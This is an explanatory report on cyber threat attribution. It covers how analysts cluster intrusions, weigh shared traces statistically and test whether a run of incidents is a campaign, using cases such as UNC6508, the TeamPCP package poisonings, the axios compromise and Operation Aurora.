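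How analysts should group incidents depends on what they want to know. They can compare code to find out who wrote a piece of malware. But several operators may have bought the same code, so finding out who is using it also requires comparing servers, victims and the order of the intruder's actions. The Diamond Model lets analysts give each feature a weight but does not tell them what the weights should be. It also warns that one grouping error leads to others. If an analyst groups two incidents because both involved a public tool, the second incident's other features become part of the group's profile and lead analysts to add more incidents that don't belong.

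### Opening, merging and splitting clusters

When Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, can't yet identify a cluster of activity, it labels the cluster "UNC", for "uncategorized", followed by a number. After attackers compromised the software company SolarWinds in 2020, Mandiant quickly published what it knew about the intruders under the name UNC2452. Many months later it merged UNC2452 into APT29, its name for the Russian group Cozy Bear. *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution* (Collier and Ronis, 2023) argues that using the UNC name first let Mandiant warn potential victims without rushing the merger. It also points out that a firm can set the bar for merging clusters so high that its customers can't respond to a threat in time.

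Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* describes how Google grades its confidence in each link between new activity and an existing group. "Confirmed" requires full confidence, "Suspected" means high or moderate confidence, and "Possible Association" means low confidence. A count of a group's incidents may be much larger if it includes possible associations.

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, has published its rules for moving a cluster through three stages:

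| Stage | What Unit 42 looks for | Example of a label |
|---|---|---|
| Activity cluster | Usually two or more related events, and a written explanation of why they are more than coincidence | CL-STA-0001 |
| Temporary group | Confidence that a single actor is involved, normally after at least six months of observation | TGR-STA-0001 |
| Named actor | High confidence, several reliable sources, and several items of evidence for each corner of the diamond | Phantom Taurus |

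The middle letters in Unit 42's cluster names give the suspected motive: STA for state-sponsored, CRI for crime, MIX for both and UNK for unknown. Phantom Taurus went through all three of Unit 42's stages. According to Anvilogic, a security company, Unit 42 published it as cluster CL-STA-0043 in June 2023, made it a temporary group in May 2024 and named it later.

Unit 42 also grades its evidence with the Admiralty System, which uses a letter from A to F for the source's reliability and a number from 1 to 6 for the information's credibility. Unit 42's own monitoring data gets an A by default, but analysts lower the grade if the intruder may have tampered with the logs.

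Under these rules, incidents 1 and 2 would be enough to open a cluster in month 2. Unit 42 would normally wait until about month 8, after the last incident in the series, to promote the cluster, though it makes exceptions when it has a lot of good evidence early. Waiting reduces the risk of treating unrelated opportunistic attacks as one actor's work, but is less useful to a developer that has to decide in month 3 whether to warn its staff.

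Analysts may add the motive label while they still know very little. If they label a new cluster STA mainly because its victims are AI developers, later readers may take the label as evidence that a state was involved.

Sometimes analysts have to split a cluster. The best-known example involves Winnti, a remote-control program in use since 2010. *Hesperus is Phosphorus* (Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador, 2025) recounts that analysts first attributed all intrusions with this program to a single "Winnti Group", and later found that several groups were using it. Collier and Ronis say that inconsistent methods and dubious clustering made the name increasingly meaningless. Splitting is harder than merging because analysts have to reassign every incident in the old cluster, possibly years after the victims deleted their logs.

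### Why firms' names for groups do not match

Cozy Bear and APT29 are two names for the same group, and many groups have more. Roa and colleagues collected 3,287 names from public sources and combined eight lists of aliases (names that supposedly refer to the same group), which gave them 977 sets of names. About 62 per cent of the sets contained only one name, and 2 per cent contained 15 or more. The groups with the most names tended to be those with the most published reports.

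Translation tables are of limited use, because firms' groups often contain different incidents as well as having different names. Suppose one firm investigates incidents 1 and 2 of the invented series, and another investigates incidents 2 and 5, both at Developer B. Each firm puts its two incidents in a cluster and names it. A table that listed the two names as synonyms would imply that the same actor was behind incidents 1 and 5, which neither firm had concluded. MITRE, which publishes a catalogue of groups and attack techniques, warns that organisations' definitions of a group may only partly overlap.

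A single wrong alias can make two groups look like one. "Grizzly Steppe" was the US government's name for an operation by two Russian groups, APT28 and APT29. One public list treated it as another name for APT29, and other lists connected it with APT28, so anyone who followed the aliases would conclude that the two groups were the same.

The largest set in the study, with 514 names, depends on an even more doubtful link. It includes many groups historically associated with China's army and Lazarus, which the US government attributes to North Korea. The only connection between these two parts is a statement by the security firm Secureworks that "Dark Seoul" is an alias of a group called Bronze Edison. Without that link, the set splits into parts of 400 and 114 names, which removes 45,600 (400 × 114) of the set's 131,841 pairs of supposed synonyms, or about 35 per cent. Roa and colleagues note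 that the public usually can't check whether such an alias is right, but recommend looking for links whose removal would break up a large set.

In 2025 Microsoft and CrowdStrike began matching their names for groups, and Google and Unit 42 agreed to contribute, as Otto reports in CyberScoop. The companies did not try to agree on one set of names. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) describes the two-word names that replaced Google's earlier ones in July 2026. The second word can indicate a country, with CASTLE for China, RELIC for Russia and NEPTUNE for North Korea. Google kept the UNC prefix for clusters at an early stage of investigation. It cautioned that direct comparisons between firms' groups are "rarely possible", because no two firms see the same attacks.

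Roa and colleagues doubt that a common standard would solve this. To confirm that they were tracking the same group, firms would have to share the underlying data, which is sensitive, commercially valuable and, in some countries, illegal to share.

### How much a shared trace is worth

Unit 42 treats common tools as weak evidence and rare ones as strong, and Trend Micro's *Threat Attribution Framework* describes a scoring system for evidence. The standard statistical method for calculating such scores comes from matching records about people. In *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter worked out how to decide whether two records in different files describe the same person. An unusual surname on both records is much better evidence of a match than a common one like Smith.

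For each item, the method compares two probabilities:

- m is the probability that the item matches if the records belong to the same person.
- u is the probability that it matches if they belong to different people.

The likelihood ratio for a match is m/u. If the item does not match, the ratio is (1 − m)/(1 − u), which is usually below 1 and so counts against a link. If the items are independent, the ratios multiply:

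odds after the evidence = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …

Fellegi and Sunter added the logarithms of the ratios, which is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. They then set two thresholds for the sum. Pairs above the upper threshold count as links, pairs below the lower one don't, and a person checks those in between.

The same calculation works for incidents, with "same actor" in place of "same person". For incidents 1 and 2, using invented probabilities, it looks like this:

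| What the incidents share | Probability if the actor is the same (m) | Probability if the actors differ (u) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loader | 0.7 | 0.01 | 70 |
| The certificate | 0.3 | 0.0005 | 600 |
| Similar targets | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |

The combined ratio is 70 × 600 × 3 = 126,000. Suppose the analyst starts with odds of 1 to 50 that the same actor was behind two incidents at AI developers. Those odds would be about right if some 50 equally active groups were attacking AI developers. Comparing the traces raises the odds to 126,000 to 50, or 2,520 to 1, which is a probability of 99.96 per cent.

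The certificate is the strongest evidence that the same actor was behind the incidents, even though that actor would use it again only three times in ten, and the similar targets add little evidence.

Now suppose that the loader is free to download, so that 30 per cent of unrelated pairs of incidents would share it, and that neither copy is signed, so there is no certificate to compare. The loader's ratio falls to 0.7/0.3, or 2.3, and the combined ratio to 7. The odds become 7 to 50, a probability of about 12 per cent. If the copies were signed with different certificates, the mismatch would multiply the odds by 0.7/0.9995, or about 0.7, and lower the probability to about 9 per cent.

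Both versions of the case could produce the same headline about two AI companies hit by the same malware. The starting odds matter much more in the weak version. If the analyst had started at 1 to 5 instead of 1 to 50, the weak case would reach 58 per cent. The strong case would reach 96 per cent even from starting odds of 1 to 5,000.

The hardest number to estimate is u for rare traces. An analyst who compares 2,000 unrelated pairs of incidents and finds no shared certificate can't conclude that u is zero. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on u at about 3/2,000, or 0.0015. At that limit, the certificate's ratio falls from 600 to 200 and the final odds are 840 to 1. The analyst would still link the incidents, but should not report the odds to three digits.

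### When traces are not independent

We can multiply the ratios only if, once we know whether the same actor carried out both incidents, one match doesn't make another more likely. The loader and the certificate could easily fail this condition. Suppose a criminal sells the loader already signed, and half of the customers who buy it around the same time get the same certificate. If two different customers use the loader, the probability that their certificates match is then 0.5, not 0.0005. If one customer carried out both incidents, it might be 0.9. The certificate's ratio is then only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the combined ratio falls to 70 × 1.8 × 3 = 378 and the probability to 88 per cent.

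If the seller is also so popular that a tenth of unrelated pairs of incidents share the loader, the loader's ratio falls from 70 to 7. The probability is then 43 per cent, although the traces are the same as in the calculation that gave 99.96 per cent.

Analysts can reduce the risk of counting the same evidence twice by asking how surprising each new match is given the matches they already have. It is safer to treat traces with a common source as one piece of evidence. For example, two server addresses in one malware file are a single clue if the file's author put both there, and so are a phishing email and a fake login page from the same ready-made kit. Unrelated incidents can also look alike because the victims use the same supplier.

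If incident 1 resembles incident 2 because of a loader, and incident 2 resembles incident 5 because of a server, incidents 1 and 5 may not resemble each other at all. An analyst who adds every incident that matches any member of a cluster can therefore build a large cluster, like the set of 514 names, from a few doubtful links.

### How accurate linking is

Security firms seldom publish how often they assign an incident to the wrong cluster, so most measured error rates come from academic experiments. In *DeepAPT* (2017), Rosenberg, Sicard and David trained a neural network to distinguish Chinese from Russian state malware by what the programs did when they ran. It classified 94.6 per cent of 1,000 test files correctly. The training and test sets shared no families of related malware, so the network could not succeed merely by recognising new versions of programs it had trained on.

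But the network could only answer Chinese or Russian, so it would have had to give a North Korean program one of those two labels. The "correct" answers also came from security analysts' earlier attributions, so the score measures agreement with those analysts, even if they were wrong.

Identifying programmers by their coding style tends to become less accurate as the number of candidates grows. In *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (2018), Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues tried to identify who wrote compiled programs from a programming contest. Their method was right up to 96 per cent of the time with 100 candidates and 83 per cent with 600. Malware is probably harder to attribute, because contestants usually write their own code and have no reason to disguise it.

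A more basic problem is that some groups are absent from the training data. Suppose a program correctly names the actor in 95 per cent of incidents by groups in its training data, but 30 per cent of new incidents are by other groups. If it must always name a group from the training data, it is right in only 0.95 × 0.7, or about 67 per cent, of new incidents. Allowing it to answer "unknown" helps, but it will then also give that answer for some incidents by groups in the training data. Another option is to sort files by similarity without naming anyone. *ADAPT it!* (Saha, Blasco and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to malware and tests it on 6,134 files from 92 groups.

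Criminologists have studied a similar problem for longer, because police also try to link crimes by the offender's behaviour. One of the largest studies, by Woodhams, Tonkin and colleagues (2019), covered 3,364 sexual offences in five countries and scored every possible pair of crimes for similarity in the offender's behaviour. A random pair of crimes by the same offender scored higher than a random pair by different offenders about 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

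This is good performance for a method based on behaviour alone, but it would still produce many false links. If the scores follow the usual bell curves, a threshold that wrongly links 10 per cent of different-offender pairs would find about 60 per cent of same-offender pairs, so a match has a likelihood ratio of about 6. A record of 100 incidents contains 4,950 pairs. If 30 of them share an actor, the method would find 18 of those and wrongly link 492 other pairs. An investigator could use the results to decide which pairs to examine, but not to accuse anyone.

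The study also tested series that the police had not solved but had linked by DNA. The figure fell from 86 to 79 per cent for these series. One likely reason is that police more easily solve series in which the crimes look alike, so solved crimes make linking seem easier than it is. Studies of cyberattacks probably have the same bias. Their data consist largely of incidents that analysts have already linked, often through obvious shared traces.

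Research since Bennell and Canter (2002) has found that the distance between two burglaries is a better guide to whether the same person committed both than how the burglar got in. Analysts of cyberattacks have no equivalent to distance, because an intruder can reach any victim from anywhere.

### UNC6508

In the case of UNC6508, the group that targets AI research in North America, the evidence linking the incidents is strong, but the evidence about who is responsible is weaker. *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026), published by Google analysts on 15 June 2026, describes intrusions at medical, academic and military research institutions in the United States and Canada.

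The earliest known intrusion began in September 2023 at a medical research institution. The attackers got into a server running REDCap, a program that medical researchers use for surveys and databases. Google could not establish how they got in, though it had seen the group probing other institutions' servers for old, vulnerable versions of REDCap. Three months later, the attackers installed custom malware that Google calls INFINITERED. It recorded usernames and passwords when people logged in, and copied itself into each new version of REDCap so that updates would not remove it.

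More than a year after the break-in, the attackers used the collected passwords to get into an administrator's account, where they set up an email rule with the misspelled name "Patroit". The rule secretly copied any email containing one of its search terms to a Gmail account the attackers controlled. iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities* puts the number of terms at nearly 150. They covered military strategy, defence technology, AI and medical research, and included particular people's email addresses and phone numbers. The activity continued until November 2025.

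The traces differ in how much they contribute to each conclusion:

| Trace | Evidence that the intrusions belong together | Evidence of a Chinese link |
|---|---|---|
| INFINITERED on several victims' servers | Strong, as long as only one group has the malware | Little by itself |
| Overlapping infrastructure | Fairly strong if the group controlled it exclusively | Little by itself |
| Attacks on REDCap servers | Weak, because the program is common in medical research | Almost none |
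| Traffic through hijacked routers and similar devices | Weak | Weak, because Chinese groups often do this but others do too |
| The search terms | Little, unless they also turn up at other victims | Moderate |

Google attributed the activity to UNC6508 "with high confidence", citing the malware, the infrastructure and the choice of targets. UNC6508 is Google's own label for this cluster, so Google was expressing confidence that the intrusions belong together. It did not specify in that statement how confident it was that the group is Chinese.

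Whitsell and colleagues relied mainly on the search terms to link the group to China, judging that they matched China's strategic interests and the past priorities of Chinese state espionage. One term was chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that broke out in China's Guangdong province in July 2025. That term is more specific to China than a general interest in defence would be, but the disease also caused a large outbreak on the French island of Réunion that year, and researchers in many countries study it. According to iTnews, Luke McNamara of Google told reporters that the group's methods were broadly consistent with those of Chinese-linked hackers. The Chinese embassy did not immediately comment, and Beijing regularly denies carrying out or condoning such hacking.

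Together, the search terms make a Chinese customer more likely than most alternatives. They don't identify an agency, though Google may have unpublished evidence. CyberScoop's *Google exposes China espionage group that’s been lurking in networks undetected* and Infosecurity Magazine both went beyond the published evidence by calling UNC6508 "state-sponsored".

UNC6508 may also be more than one team. Whitsell told CyberScoop that Google had "some evidence to suggest this is a large threat group with multiple sub-teams", but had not confirmed this. If he is right, INFINITERED may link intrusions by different people who work for the same organisation. If the teams belong to separate organisations that share the malware, Google will have to split the cluster, as analysts did with Winnti. The long gaps between the break-in, the malware and the email rule are consistent with either several teams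 dividing the work or one patient team.

Google told CyberScoop that UNC6508 did not overlap with any publicly known group, so a program limited to known groups would have picked the wrong one. Google believes the known victims are only a fraction of the total, and none of those it described is a frontier AI developer. If such a developer found INFINITERED on a server, that would be good evidence of a link to these intrusions, but an intruder's use of hijacked routers and interest in AI research would not be enough.

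## Testing whether a series is more than coincidence

Several incidents within a few months can make people suspect a campaign, even when the incidents share no rare trace. The invented series, with seven incidents at four AI developers in six months, could easily do so. Before concluding that there was a campaign, the analyst should find out how often such a run would happen without one and what else could have caused it.

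### Four reasons for a run of incidents

A series of incidents can arise by chance, because independent events aren't evenly spaced. A shared exposure, such as a common supplier or software package, can cause similar incidents at companies that no attacker singled out. Better detection or reporting can raise the number of known incidents even if the number of attacks stays the same. The remaining explanation is that one actor, or several working together, carried out the incidents for a common purpose.

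| Reason | Timing | Targets | Methods | Victims outside the AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Irregular, with gaps and bunches | No pattern beyond the usual one | Mostly different | As many as usual |
| Common exposure | Bunched around one flaw, breach or software release | Whoever uses the product or supplier | The same way in | Many, usually most of the victims |
| Better detection or reporting | A jump in reports when a new tool or rule arrives, though many intrusions began earlier | The usual ones, with more minor and failed cases | The same mix as before | A similar rise wherever the tool or rule applies |
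| Coordination | Follows the actor's plans and working pace | Fit a purpose | Private tools in common, or one incident that prepares another | Few, unless they fit the same purpose |

Analysts can easily overlook the last column because a list of incidents at AI developers leaves out victims in other industries. An analyst who finds the same infected package at two AI developers should ask how many hospitals and banks also installed it.

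An analyst can test whether better detection explains a cluster of reports by dating each incident from the day the intruder got in instead of the day someone noticed. If a new monitoring tool has merely uncovered old intrusions, the cluster will spread out over earlier months. Publicity can also increase the number of reports, which is one of the difficulties with Havana syndrome, the unexplained illnesses that US officials abroad began reporting in 2016.

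### A count test on the invented series

Suppose earlier records lead the analyst to expect four incidents at AI developers in six months. If incidents occur independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows the Poisson distribution. With λ incidents expected, the probability of exactly k is

e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

At a steady average rate of four incidents per half-year (λ = 4), seven or more would occur by chance in about 11 per cent of half-years, or about once every four or five years.

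The result depends heavily on what the analyst counts:

| Count | Observed | Expected | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 7 | 4 | 11% |
| The two package infections as one event | 6 | 4 | 21% |
| Successful break-ins only | 5 | 4 | 37% |
| All incidents, if better detection has doubled the expected number | 7 | 8 | 69% |

One poisoned package caused both incident 3 and incident 4, so counting them separately breaks the test's assumption that incidents are independent. An analyst who counts them as one should also merge earlier infections that came from the same package, which may push the expected number below four. The third row matters if the earlier records left out failed attempts, as most do. The new count would then include incidents 6 and 7, which failed, while the old count left out similar attempts.

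Real campaigns raise the same problem on a larger scale. Pluto Security's *TeamPCP/ UNC6780* (2026) counts 37 incidents in the attacks by UNC6780, the criminal group that poisons open-source packages. Australian police estimate that the group's campaign affected more than 1,000 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026). The figures are compatible because the first counts incidents and the second counts victims. An analyst who compared the number of victims with an expected number of attacks would find a huge but meaningless excess.

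The expected number is uncertain. If it is based on eight incidents in the previous year, the full record is 15 incidents in 18 months. At a steady rate, each incident had a one in three chance of falling in the last six months, and the chance that seven or more did is 20 per cent rather than 11.

A figure like 11 per cent is the probability of seeing so many incidents if only chance is at work. Readers often mistake it for the probability that the series is a coincidence. To judge between explanations, the analyst has to compare how well each predicts the count. Exactly seven incidents would occur 6 per cent of the time if nothing had changed, 15 per cent if a campaign had raised the expected number to seven, and 14 per cent if better detection had raised it to eight. The count therefore favours a campaign over chance by only about 2.5 to 1, and hardly helps to distinguish a campaign from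 better detection.

A count that looks normal doesn't rule out a campaign either. If four incidents are expected, the count must reach nine before the probability of seeing at least that many by chance falls below the conventional 5 per cent. A campaign that raised the expected number to seven would produce nine or more only 27 per cent of the time, so the test would usually miss it. Even if exactly four incidents occurred, one actor could have carried out all of them.

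### Choosing the period afterwards

The 11 per cent figure is also valid only if the analyst chose the six months before looking at the data. In practice, people tend to notice a busy period first and then count its incidents. Suppose the analyst has three years of records and picks the busiest half-year. Three years contain six separate half-years, and the chance that at least one has seven or more incidents is 1 − 0.89⁶, or about 50 per cent.

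Even that figure is too low, because the busiest six months can begin on any day. A scan statistic corrects for this. The analyst slides a six-month window along the whole three years, records the largest number of incidents it contains, and works out how often chance would produce a maximum at least that large. One way is to simulate thousands of random three-year histories and slide the same window along each. An approximation by the statistician Joseph Naus avoids the simulation and gives about 79 per cent here, so most three-year records with a steady rate of four incidents per half-year contain a six-month run at least as busy as the invented series. The busiest window would need 12 incidents instead of nine to bring the probability below 5 per cent.

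Choosing a pattern after seeing the incidents is as misleading as choosing a period that way. If we count the package infections as one event, the invented series has six events, one in each month. The chance that six random events would fall in six different months is 6!/6⁶, or 1.5 per cent. An analyst might conclude that one team was working steadily through a list, but would have found four incidents in one week, or a break-in after every new model release, equally striking. With ten such patterns, each with an independent 1.5 per cent chance of appearing, the chance of finding at least one is 14 per cent.

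The cleanest way to test a suspected series is to use the old data only to form the suspicion and then test it on new data. The analyst writes down the period, the group of companies and the definition of an incident, then tests the suspicion on the next six months. A developer that may be the next victim should check its logs without waiting for the result.

### Signs of coordination

Counting incidents can't distinguish coordination from the other reasons, so the analyst has to look at how the incidents relate to one another. One way is to compare pairs of incidents for shared tools, as in the scoring of incidents 1 and 2. Some signs of coordination can appear even when the incidents don't look alike.

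A password stolen in one incident and used in another is among the best evidence that the two are connected. In incident 5, someone used a contractor's account at Developer B, two months after the loader infected machines there in incident 2. If one of those machines held the contractor's password, incident 2 probably supplied the access for incident 5. Different actors may still have carried out the two incidents, because criminals sell stolen passwords, and two months left plenty of time for a sale, which a gap of a few hours would not have.

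In a campaign with divided tasks, the incidents may have nothing in common except that one provides what the next needs. Suppose the fake recruiters in incident 7 approached only those engineers at Developer D whose names were in files the intruder opened in incident 4. The recruiters and the intruder would then probably be working together, even though the intruder used a poisoned package and the recruiters used job offers. Criminal groups also divide tasks, so the division does not point to a state in particular. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that UNC6780 made money from the credentials it stole by partnering with ransomware and extortion groups.

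Attackers may also reveal a link between incidents by how they react to exposure. Suppose Developer A publishes the address of the server behind the loader, and within two days that server and two others, used in incidents 3 and 5, go offline. If 5 per cent of unrelated servers of this kind go offline in any two days, the chance that both of the others would do so by coincidence is 0.25 per cent. If a single actor ran all three, the chance might be 50 per cent, which would make the likelihood ratio 200. Before relying on this ratio, the analyst would have to check that the servers did not belong to one hosting company that had removed its suspicious customers.

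Antipov (2026), in *Google внедрила своего человека в одну из крупнейших хакерских группировок*, relays a Wired story about a Mandiant analyst who spent several weeks undercover in a chat with about a dozen participants in the hacking group UNC6780. The group had shared access to its victims with another gang, ShinyHunters, which kept the ransom money for itself. After the quarrel that followed, UNC6780 moved its stolen data to a new server and expelled several people, including the analyst. An outsider who saw only the servers could have inferred from the move that someone was making decisions for the whole group.

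Finally, the attackers may be choosing their targets according to a plan. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that a group the security firm Proofpoint calls China-aligned impersonated a former White House official and an Anthropic employee to steal the logins of AI policy experts. Neither chance nor a shared software package would explain why the group targeted experts in that field.

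The staffing firm in the invented series allows a rough calculation of this kind. Incidents 5 and 6 might only mean that criminals had broken into the firm and were trying its clients one after another. Suppose the firm has 60 clients, six of which are AI developers. If the criminals had picked two clients at random, the probability that both were AI developers would be 6/60 × 5/59, or less than 1 per cent. So if the other 58 clients check their logs and find no sign of an intrusion, somebody probably chose AI developers on purpose. If they haven't checked, the calculation shows little, because A and B may simply have better monitoring.

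### States that look uncoordinated, and strangers that look coordinated

Teams that work for the same government may leave no sign of coordination, because they may belong to rival services, hire different contractors and keep their operations secret from one another. In 2016, CrowdStrike found two Russian groups, APT28 and APT29, in the network of the US Democratic National Committee. They had separately stolen the same passwords, and CrowdStrike saw no sign that either group knew about the other. An analyst comparing their tools would have been right to put them in different clusters but wrong to conclude that they worked for different governments. Evidence about orders, budgets or who received the stolen data could show that two groups serve the same government, but victims rarely have any.

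Unrelated intrusions can also look like a series, because a valuable target attracts several unconnected groups. If five such groups each picked one of ten AI developers at random, there would be a 70 per cent chance that at least two picked the same one. Real attackers prefer the leading developers, which makes overlap even more likely. A new model or a newly published software flaw can also prompt several groups to act in the same week.

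According to Infosecurity Magazine's account of Google's September 2026 report, UNC6508 and extortion gangs both wanted AI research. UNC6508 collected it quietly, while the gangs threatened to publish it, which suggests separate motives.

### UNC6780's poisoned packages

The attacks by UNC6780, also called TeamPCP, involved both coordination and common exposure. They began with Trivy, a free program from the company Aqua that checks software for security flaws. After disclosing a breach on 1 March 2026, Aqua replaced its passwords and keys over several days instead of all at once. Aqua believes this could have let the attacker use a still-valid key to steal the new ones, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026).

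The next steps took eight days, by the dates in Help Net Security's *TeamPCP’s attack spree slows, but threat escalates with ransomware pivot* (2026). The group poisoned Trivy on 19 March, tools from the security company Checkmarx on 23 March, LiteLLM on 24 March and a package from the telecommunications company Telnyx on 27 March. LiteLLM is a program that connects applications to more than 100 language models. Xakep's *В Австралии арестовали двух участников хак-группы TeamPCP* (2026) reports that the attackers used data from the Trivy attack to attack Checkmarx, and that LiteLLM's build system ran the poisoned Trivy, which gave the attackers the token they needed to publish poisoned versions of LiteLLM.

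Each theft supplied the access for a later one within days, which is strong evidence that the same people, or close partners, were behind the chain. The companies that installed LiteLLM, though, were connected by common exposure. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that the security firm CloudSEK found the attack had collected keys and other secrets from more than 2,500 organisations. Updates by Hartman (2026), an instructor at the security training organisation SANS, list the European Commission and Cisco among the wider campaign's victims outside the AI industry.

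In May the group poisoned hundreds more packages, including some from the French AI developer Mistral AI. It then offered about 5 gigabytes of Mistral's source code for $25,000 and threatened to leak it, according to The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026). An intelligence service that wanted the code would be very unlikely to advertise it, especially at such a low price. But someone who tracked only attacks on AI companies would have recorded LiteLLM, Mistral and OpenAI as victims within two months, and might well have suspected a campaign against the industry.

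The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) describes a criminal group that extorts its victims, and Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido told KrebsOnSecurity that its members were "not a state actor". Help Net Security reports that Aikido researchers also found a component that wiped machines located in Iran. Taken alone, that component could have made a state look even more likely, because it resembles the work of a government hostile to Iran. In August, Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of belonging to the group; neither has been convicted. The group's self-described spokesperson, whom KrebsOnSecurity identifies as one of the two, said in July that he had stopped working for it in March, just before the LiteLLM attack.

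It is also unclear who belongs to the group. Google's Austin Larsen described it to KrebsOnSecurity as "a peer community of individually-skilled actors" around one central figure. In May someone published the code of the group's self-spreading worm, and the group offered a $1,000 prize for the largest attack carried out with it. Since then, use of the worm has been only weak evidence of the group's involvement. Even before that it was not conclusive, because the group had cloned the worm from one that unknown attackers released in 2025, according to Eriksen in Help Net Security's report on the arrests.

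### The axios compromise

On 31 March 2026, four days after the Telnyx attack, someone poisoned axios, a package that JavaScript programs use to communicate over the internet. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, attributed this attack to a different group, UNC1069, although the timing and method both suggested another attack by UNC6780.

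The attacker had taken over an axios maintainer's account and added a malicious component to two new versions. Anyone who installed either version during the next three hours or so also installed a program that let the attacker run commands on their machine. The main version of axios is downloaded more than 100 million times a week, or about 1.8 million times in an average three hours, although many of the downloads during the attack would have been of older, clean versions.

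Google's evidence came from the malware and the servers. The malware was an updated version of a program Google had already attributed to UNC1069. Both versions identified themselves to their server with the same unusual text and saved further malware in the same folders. The attacker's server had also received connections from a VPN machine that UNC1069 had used before. Different people can use the same VPN machine, so the similarity between the two versions is stronger evidence, provided nobody else has the code.

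Microsoft also attributed the attack to North Korean hackers, according to CPO Magazine's *Axios Supply Chain Attack Hits OpenAI*. CrowdStrike attributed it with moderate confidence to a group it calls Stardust Chollima, according to VPNCentral's *North Korea-linked hackers likely used the Axios npm compromise*. All three companies could study the same malware, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had worked from different evidence. Google calls UNC1069 a "financially motivated North Korea-nexus threat actor", which does not specify whether the government ordered the attack, took a share of the profits or tolerated it.

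OpenAI was one of the victims. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that an automated process downloaded and ran the poisoned version. The process had access to the certificate that proves to Mac users that an app comes from OpenAI. A thief could have used it to make malware look like ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded from the order of events that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, but the company replaced it anyway. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or intellectual property.

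OpenAI was probably not the intended target. The malware went to anyone who installed axios in those three hours, and UNC1069 usually attacks cryptocurrency and financial technology companies. A configuration error exposed OpenAI's process, which had no minimum waiting period for new packages. OpenAI has an interest in appearing to be an accidental victim, but the facts about the package and the group don't depend on its account. Signs that the attackers treated OpenAI differently from other victims after getting in would be a reason to reconsider, although they could have recognised its value only then.

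OpenAI was infected again six weeks later. Its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes how a poisoned package from the open-source project TanStack infected two employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials. OpenAI had started introducing stricter controls after the axios attack, but they had not reached those two devices. The affected code repositories contained signing certificates, so the company had to replace its certificates a second time. OpenAI did not name a culprit, but The Hacker News attributes the TanStack attack to UNC6780. The two infections therefore appear to have come from unrelated groups, although the headlines alone might have suggested that one determined actor was after OpenAI's certificates.

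A record of incidents at AI developers should separately note whether the attacker chose the victim. The axios case belongs in a count of North Korea-linked incidents that reached an AI developer, but it is very little evidence that North Korea was trying to steal OpenAI's models. An analyst would be mistaken to use it to raise the estimated probability that North Korea was behind the next unexplained break-in at OpenAI.

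## How investigators have judged other series of incidents

Investigators in other fields have had to decide whether a run of incidents was a campaign and whether a state was behind it. Some of their first judgements can now be checked against years of later evidence. People suspected a government early on in the 2009 break-ins at Google and other companies, the illnesses called Havana syndrome and the damage to cables in the Baltic Sea, but later evidence has supported that suspicion much more strongly in some cases than in others.

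### Operation Aurora

In mid-December 2009 Google detected an intrusion into its corporate network. A month later, it announced in *A new approach to China* (2010) that the attack had come from China and that the intruders had stolen intellectual property and targeted at least 20 other large companies. Dark Reading's *Chinese Spy Agency Behind Google Cyber Attack, Report Claims* lists those companies' industries as the internet, finance, technology, media and chemicals.

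According to the New York Times that week, Google's engineers got into a computer in Taiwan that they suspected the attackers of using, and found signs there of attacks on at least 33 other companies, including Adobe and Juniper Networks. Most of these companies had not reported anything to Google. The discovery let Google identify victims that had not noticed the attacks, and finding the signs on one computer gave it a reason to think the attacks were connected. Krebs on Security (2010) reported that Google was still notifying the victims when it went public. Dark Reading also gives the figure of 33 other companies, citing a report by the security firm iDefense, but both counts may come from the same computer.

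Google described the break-in separately from another discovery, that outsiders were routinely reading the Gmail accounts of dozens of people who campaign for human rights in China. It kept the two apart because the outsiders had not got into those accounts through a breach at Google. The aims were similar, since Google believed that a primary goal of the break-in was to reach Chinese activists' accounts (and that the attackers had failed). But merging the two would have made the intrusion seem to have dozens more victims, with no technical evidence linking them to it.

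Investigators linked the intrusions at different companies through the malware. The security firm McAfee found that the attackers had used a flaw in Internet Explorer that Microsoft had not yet fixed, and named the operation "Aurora" after a folder in a file path left in the malware. Few attackers were likely to know about the flaw at first, so an infection through it in December 2009 probably belonged to the series. After someone published working attack code in mid-January 2010, anyone could use the flaw, so an infection that February might have been unrelated.

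Some of the early links were wrong or weak. iDefense first said that the attackers had sent infected PDF files, then withdrew the claim. It also suggested that Aurora continued a July 2009 attack on about 100 technology companies, because servers in the two attacks had IP addresses only six apart. Both addresses belonged to Linode, a company that rents servers to anyone, so different customers could easily have been renting the two servers.

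The evidence that the Chinese state was involved also varied in quality:

| Evidence | How good it is |
|---|---|
| Investigators traced the attacks to computers at two Chinese schools, according to the New York Times | Weak. Both schools denied involvement, and an attacker could have hijacked their machines |
| Joe Stewart of the security firm SecureWorks found an error-checking routine in the malware that he had otherwise seen only on Chinese-language websites | Almost worthless. Programmers soon pointed out that the routine had circulated in English for years |
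| The intruders wanted Chinese activists' accounts | Fairly strong, because few others would take such a risk for them |
| A Chinese contact told the US embassy in Beijing that the Politburo had directed the intrusion, according to a leaked diplomatic cable | Weak to moderate. It is one person's account, probably second-hand |
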